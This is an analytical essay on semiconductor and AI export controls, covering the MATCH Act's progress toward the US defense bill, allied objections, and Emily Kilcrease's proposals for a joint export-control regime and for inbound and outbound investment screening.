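Allied governments also object that they are being asked to give up Chinese revenue while US companies may still sell China some advanced AI chips. After tariffs and sudden reversals in US trade policy, many see a pattern of Washington asking others to make sacrifices that American firms avoid. The Dutch revenue at risk includes sales of new machines and maintenance of the many already in China.

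Egan and Nie accept that another firm step would strain relations with allies, but they think it is justified because those relations have already survived major shocks and one more is unlikely to break them. But if goodwill from cooperation on Russia helped produce the 2023 understanding, those shocks could make the next negotiation harder, because the US government has used up much of that goodwill. Egan and Nie also suggest that the United States tighten its own chip controls, which addresses the complaint more directly.

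Allies may also argue that stricter controls will push China to build its own equipment faster. Egan and Nie reply that imports already help China do this, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and from the foreign technicians who service them. Stopping the imports would remove that source of learning, but it would also give Chinese factories less reason to stay with foreign suppliers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

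*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War export control regime CoCom, finds that Washington, frustrated with enforcement, imposed extraterritorial controls on its allies, which caused political crises in the alliances. Conditions for cooperation were also more favorable then than they are today. The 2023 approach avoided a public confrontation by leaving China unnamed and the terms unpublished. The MATCH Act would give allies a public deadline and a list of Chinese companies, making it harder for them to present their rules as neutral. When senators moved toward adding the act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill in July, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

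Companies have commercial interests on both sides. A July report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes significant tech industry opposition to all three measures. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which criticizes the controls, attributes Congress's enthusiasm to lobbying and cites a Reuters report that the US memory-chip maker Micron was a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Micron competes with CXMT and YMTC, so it would gain if they could not expand. That is a reason to examine Micron's claims carefully, but the gaps in the controls exist regardless of its interest.

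### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. All three chip bills had passed their House committees by large bipartisan majorities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter from supporters to House leaders. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the full package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so it is a good way to pass measures that might fail on their own. The chip bills could still be dropped, however, and in 2025 Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove an earlier chip measure from the defense bill.

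Negotiators have softened the rule on servicing. The original bill would have banned ASML and other companies from maintaining restricted machines in China, while the revised version would require them to get US permission. Depending on how often the US grants permission, China's machines could keep running almost as before or the rule could amount to a ban, and a future administration could move from one to the other without a new law. Allied companies would also depend on US officials to fulfill service contracts with their own customers.

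One of the accompanying measures, the AI Overwatch Act, partly addresses the complaint about unequal costs. It would stop Nvidia and other US companies from selling Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Washington could then tell the Dutch and Japanese that US firms were giving up sales too. That argument would be stronger if the administration's stated policy didn't already keep Blackwell chips out of China.

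Kilcrease does not appear to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act. Egan and Nie support it, but they work in a different CNAS program. Her earlier writing could be used to argue for or against the bill. If allies meet the deadline, the bill will have worked as the kind of incentive she favors. If they miss the deadline and Washington does not use the waiver, the bill would require US rules for foreign toolmakers without an agreement, which she described in 2023 as the worst outcome.

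## Her proposals for joint export controls and investment rules

In April 2022, six months before the US chip rules, Kilcrease called for a new organization in which close allies would agree on export controls and on some investment rules. She made the proposal in testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and she wanted to build on the allies' unusually close work on the Russia controls. Her organization would have been broader and more permanent than the 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, which covered one industry.

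### A regime beside Wassenaar

Kilcrease had three complaints about the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members cannot aim its controls at China. It covers only items whose technical features suit them to both civilian and military use, which makes it hard to list an emerging technology before anyone knows its applications. Her third complaint was that Russia is a member. She did not object to making decisions by consensus if Russia was excluded.

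The record of the other regimes supports her on Russia. Kevin Wolf (2024), a former assistant secretary of commerce who also wants a new regime, pointed out in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, is the only one of the four main export control regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member. It is also the only one to have made material changes to its controls in recent years. At Wassenaar, adding an item can take up to three years even when conditions are good, according to Allen and Goldston (2025) in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

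Kilcrease's regime would operate alongside Wassenaar and gradually make it less important to the allies. She gave it four objectives:

- Promote international security and the members' common security. Members could use export controls as sanctions, support a non-member such as Ukraine, or move important supply chains away from China.
- Prevent destabilizing build-ups of weapons, and keep dual-use technology for such weapons away from countries of concern.
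- Promote technological leadership in fields that matter to the members' national security and foreign policy.
- Support human rights and democratic institutions.

The first members would include at least the European Union, Japan, and the US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea and Taiwan were not on this minimum list, although both are essential to chip production.

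Wassenaar also leaves licensing decisions to each member. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation*, noted that the allies have had no formal way to align these decisions since CoCom. Kilcrease thought the new regime would need common licensing rules or a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not approve sales that another member has refused. She did not set out a procedure, but a case might go like this:

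1. Japan refuses a license for an etching machine ordered by a Chinese chip factory and notifies the other members.
2. The factory orders an equivalent machine from a German company.
3. German officials see the Japanese notice and refuse the sale too.

Such a rule would deal directly with backfilling and still be looser than CoCom's veto. But the strictest member could set policy for the rest. The United States usually refuses licenses for advanced chips bound for China, and its refusals would bind allies that prefer to judge each application separately. Members would also have to agree on when two machines are equivalent.

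Another difficulty is that the objectives are broad. CoCom's members also meant to restrict only sensitive technology, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how their controls kept expanding, partly because civilian industry also supports an army. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department listed critical technologies in 15 broad areas. A report behind the list argued for controlling even computers in commercial use, on the grounds that they would help prepare Soviet society for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave supplier countries more reason to defect.

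Kilcrease's objectives on supply chains and technological leadership could justify a similar expansion. She recognized some of the danger, warning that the risk of plain protectionism grew as Washington moved further from a well-defined idea of national security. Wolf says more bluntly that no ally will adopt a control just to help US industry. Allies would need continual reassurance that a regime with technological leadership among its stated aims was not imposing controls for that reason.

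### Which technologies to protect together

The United States and the European Union already had a forum for these discussions, the Trade and Technology Council, which they created in 2021. In its first joint statement, the council said export controls should also respond to human rights abuses, the merging of civilian and military industry, and coercive ways of acquiring technology. Wolf and colleagues called this the first time since the Cold War that a US ally had publicly accepted such aims. They also warned that choosing the items to control would be "amazingly difficult," since most are sold around the world.

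Kilcrease proposed three tests for choosing technologies that the United States and Europe should protect together. The technology should be held mainly by them and their allies. It should be fundamental to their future leadership in innovation. It should also be relevant to national security, broadly defined to include infrastructure and emerging technologies as well as the defense industry. She gave AI as an example of unfinished work, because the two sides agreed that it was important but had no shared view of which parts were most sensitive and open to Chinese exploitation.

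The table illustrates her tests by applying them to two technologies, but she did not make these assessments. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable computers.

| Test | DUV immersion machines | AI models with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly in allied hands | Yes: Dutch and Japanese companies dominate production | No: Chinese developers also make strong models, and anyone can keep a copy |
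| Fundamental to future innovation | Yes, although EUV machines matter more for the most advanced chips | Yes: other developers build on them |
| Relevant to security | Yes: they can make some advanced chips | Yes: users could turn them to cyberattacks or weapons research |

DUV machines pass her tests even though China already owns several hundred, because the tests cover who holds a technology and why it matters, but not how much a new control could still achieve.

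Downloadable models fail the first test and would be very hard to control anyway. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), another testimony to the commission, Kilcrease called open-source models "inherently impractical to control" because anyone online can get them. US export rules may also exempt them as published software. She expected many, if not all, of the most powerful models to be open source. That has not happened, because the leading US developers keep the weights of their best models private.

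Private model weights are easier to control than published ones. Allen and Goldston report that the United States first added model weights to its control list in January 2025, as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule.

### Whether allies have the legal powers

A regime's decisions have no force until each member puts them into its own law. In 2022 Wolf and colleagues explained that this would be hard in Europe because the EU cannot order its member states to control items that the multilateral regimes have not listed, and changing this would require every member state to agree. The European Commission had sought broader powers since 2016, but by 2021 the member states had accepted only limited controls on cyber-surveillance technology.

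Member states could still act individually. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. They had rarely used it, and they would have to interpret "public security" more broadly than before to apply it to China's technology ambitions. They had even less power over particular buyers and uses.

Kilcrease told the Senate in January 2024 that most allies could not easily go beyond the multilateral lists, but Allen and Goldston found several that had done so. The Netherlands used Article 9 for its 2023 equipment rules, and Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949. Spain, France, Germany and Italy had also introduced national controls by early 2025. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why the Dutch and Japanese acted late. They leave open whether the cause was weak political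 will or poor US diplomacy.

Kilcrease's summary to the Senate was too strong, since the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in force. She, Wolf and Helder had been more accurate in their joint comments, where they identified Article 9 as the likely route and political will as the main obstacle.

The evidence supports her point better for other kinds of control. The EU has no Entity List of its own, so it has to use sanctions against specific organizations, which require unanimity. By March 2025, no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. Every ally in the study, not just Japan and the Netherlands, also had a gap in its controls on services for Chinese chip factories.

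A 2019 case shows why these powers matter. Japan began requiring individual licenses for certain chemicals sold to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. The move was legal because Japan had nothing like the foreign direct product rule.

Allies may be able to close some gaps without copying the US system, because some governments can get a similar result through other laws. South Korea has used a law on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, and Taiwan restricts what its citizens and firms may do for China's chip industry.

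### Foreign investment coming in

Kilcrease would give the new regime a smaller role in reviewing foreign investments. Each deal depends on its own facts, so she thought it impractical for members to decide cases together. They could share analysis of investment trends and agree on which technologies were strategic, but each government would make its own decisions. She hoped that the United States and Europe would reach similar decisions about similar investors seeking similar technology.

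Unless allies also screen foreign investment, a buyer turned away in one country can try another. Kilcrease reports that new Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021. US officials worried that China would look for comparable technology elsewhere. They had previously done little to promote investment screening abroad, partly because they feared it would create barriers to US companies. Around the time of the 2018 CFIUS reforms, they began pressing allies to screen investments and offering technical help, and many countries created or strengthened their own systems. This is one of the better examples of allied alignment, and it did not require a new regime.

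Allied rules also affect how CFIUS treats allied investors. If a European company with large operations in China wants to buy a sensitive US business, CFIUS may worry that the technology will reach China through the buyer. If European controls were stronger, CFIUS could leave more of that risk to European authorities. Kilcrease thinks it may be overextending itself on such cases. In 2022, CFIUS attached conditions to 41 deals, the most since the reforms, even though Chinese investment had fallen. The figure does not show how many of them involved allied investors.

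The Treasury secretary can authorize CFIUS to share details of a transaction with certain allies but rarely does. To make cooperation easier, Kilcrease suggested that Congress let the secretary delegate that power to the deputy secretary. She also suggested that CFIUS report to Congress on whether its process is discouraging allied investors. Qualified investors from a few close allies can already skip review of some smaller stakes and real estate purchases.

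International mergers are a harder problem because Chinese regulators may also have to approve them and can demand concessions in return. Kilcrease suggested that US and European authorities reserve the right to require changes to a deal if those concessions threatened security. She admitted that companies could then face contradictory orders.

She wanted CFIUS to have more power over smaller foreign stakes in AI developers whose technology is not on the export control lists. Chinese venture investors had joined funding rounds worth more than $2 billion for US AI companies since the 2018 reforms, although the data did not show how sensitive those companies were. In 2023 she proposed a special export control category that would apply only to investment reviews involving a few high-risk countries. By 2024 she favored letting CFIUS define the technologies itself, still with the aim of sparing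 allied investors.

### Investment going out

Kilcrease's "fourth prong" would extend each existing form of export control to outbound investment. Washington could ban US financing for Chinese versions of a listed technology, for a prohibited use, or for any company on the Entity List. Members of the new regime would decide for each technology whether to add an investment restriction to an export control. She thought a general system for screening outbound investment would be too much for most members.

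She expected a US-only investment rule to "almost certainly fail." Money crosses borders more easily than machines, and investors from other countries can quickly replace Americans. By her figures, China received $181 billion of foreign direct investment in 2021, less than $3 billion of it from the United States. China's Covid restrictions probably reduced the US figure, but even the $9 billion of a stronger year would have been only about 5% of the total.

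These figures are better evidence about the supply of capital than about her proposal, which would restrict only investment that comes with management expertise or similar benefits. She would leave passive investment alone because China can easily get capital elsewhere. A US-only rule could last longer if few foreign investors offer the same expertise. Kilcrease says they can supply it, but the figures cover all direct investment, so they don't show whether foreign investors would do so in chips or AI.

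She also warned against making the US rule too broad. According to one estimate she cited, some proposals would have covered 43% of US investment flows into China. If other countries copied such a rule, they might block US investors. She recommended starting with mandatory notifications, bans on the clearest military risks and wider restrictions on named Chinese companies, then screening whole sectors later, beginning with chips. This gradual approach would allow time to work with allies, but most of them were waiting for the United States to go first.

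The United States went first, with President Joe Biden ordering restrictions on US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology in August 2023. They took effect in January 2025. In testimony published by CNAS (2024), Kilcrease said the order broadly matched her recommendations, but that relying on executive action was not ideal in the long term. Congress wrote outbound investment restrictions into law in the annual defense act in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations.

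Europe has moved more slowly. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a nonbinding recommendation that member states review their companies' investments abroad in the same three fields. The United States entered 2026 with an outbound investment law that the EU had not matched, the situation Kilcrease had warned about.

Kilcrease had hoped that the US and EU would negotiate a common approach in the Trade and Technology Council, which last met at ministerial level under Biden in April 2024. In August 2025, Washington and Brussels promised to cooperate on investment reviews and export controls in a joint statement on trade rather than through the council.

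### From one regime to several options

In 2022 Kilcrease called a new regime "the right next step," but in January 2024 she presented it to the Senate as one of several options. Another was to negotiate broader agreements that would also cover investment and supply chains. A third was to help allies strengthen their own legal powers so that the United States could form coalitions as needed, as it had with the Netherlands and Japan. She said the right approach would be whichever won broad support, and acknowledged that important partners doubted a formal regime would work.

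Wolf knew of those doubts but still recommended a new regime four months later. He proposed rewarding members with lower trade barriers and better market access, and appointing a senior US official to work on allied controls full time. Those rewards would be harder to offer now, after the US tariff increases of 2025.

An ad hoc coalition needs only the countries that make a particular product, so it can form more quickly than a regime with a dozen or more members. Allen and Goldston describe a similar informal practice called "Wassenaar minus one," in which like-minded countries coordinate controls on items missing from the official lists. But governments have to negotiate again for each new technology, and nothing like a no-undercut rule binds them between negotiations.

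Allied governments will need legal authority to impose controls and enough staff to enforce them, whichever arrangement they choose. Kilcrease asked Congress to fund more diplomacy and technical help for this purpose, and to set realistic interim goals while governments considered anything more formal. That work would be useful even if the allies never agreed to a new regime.
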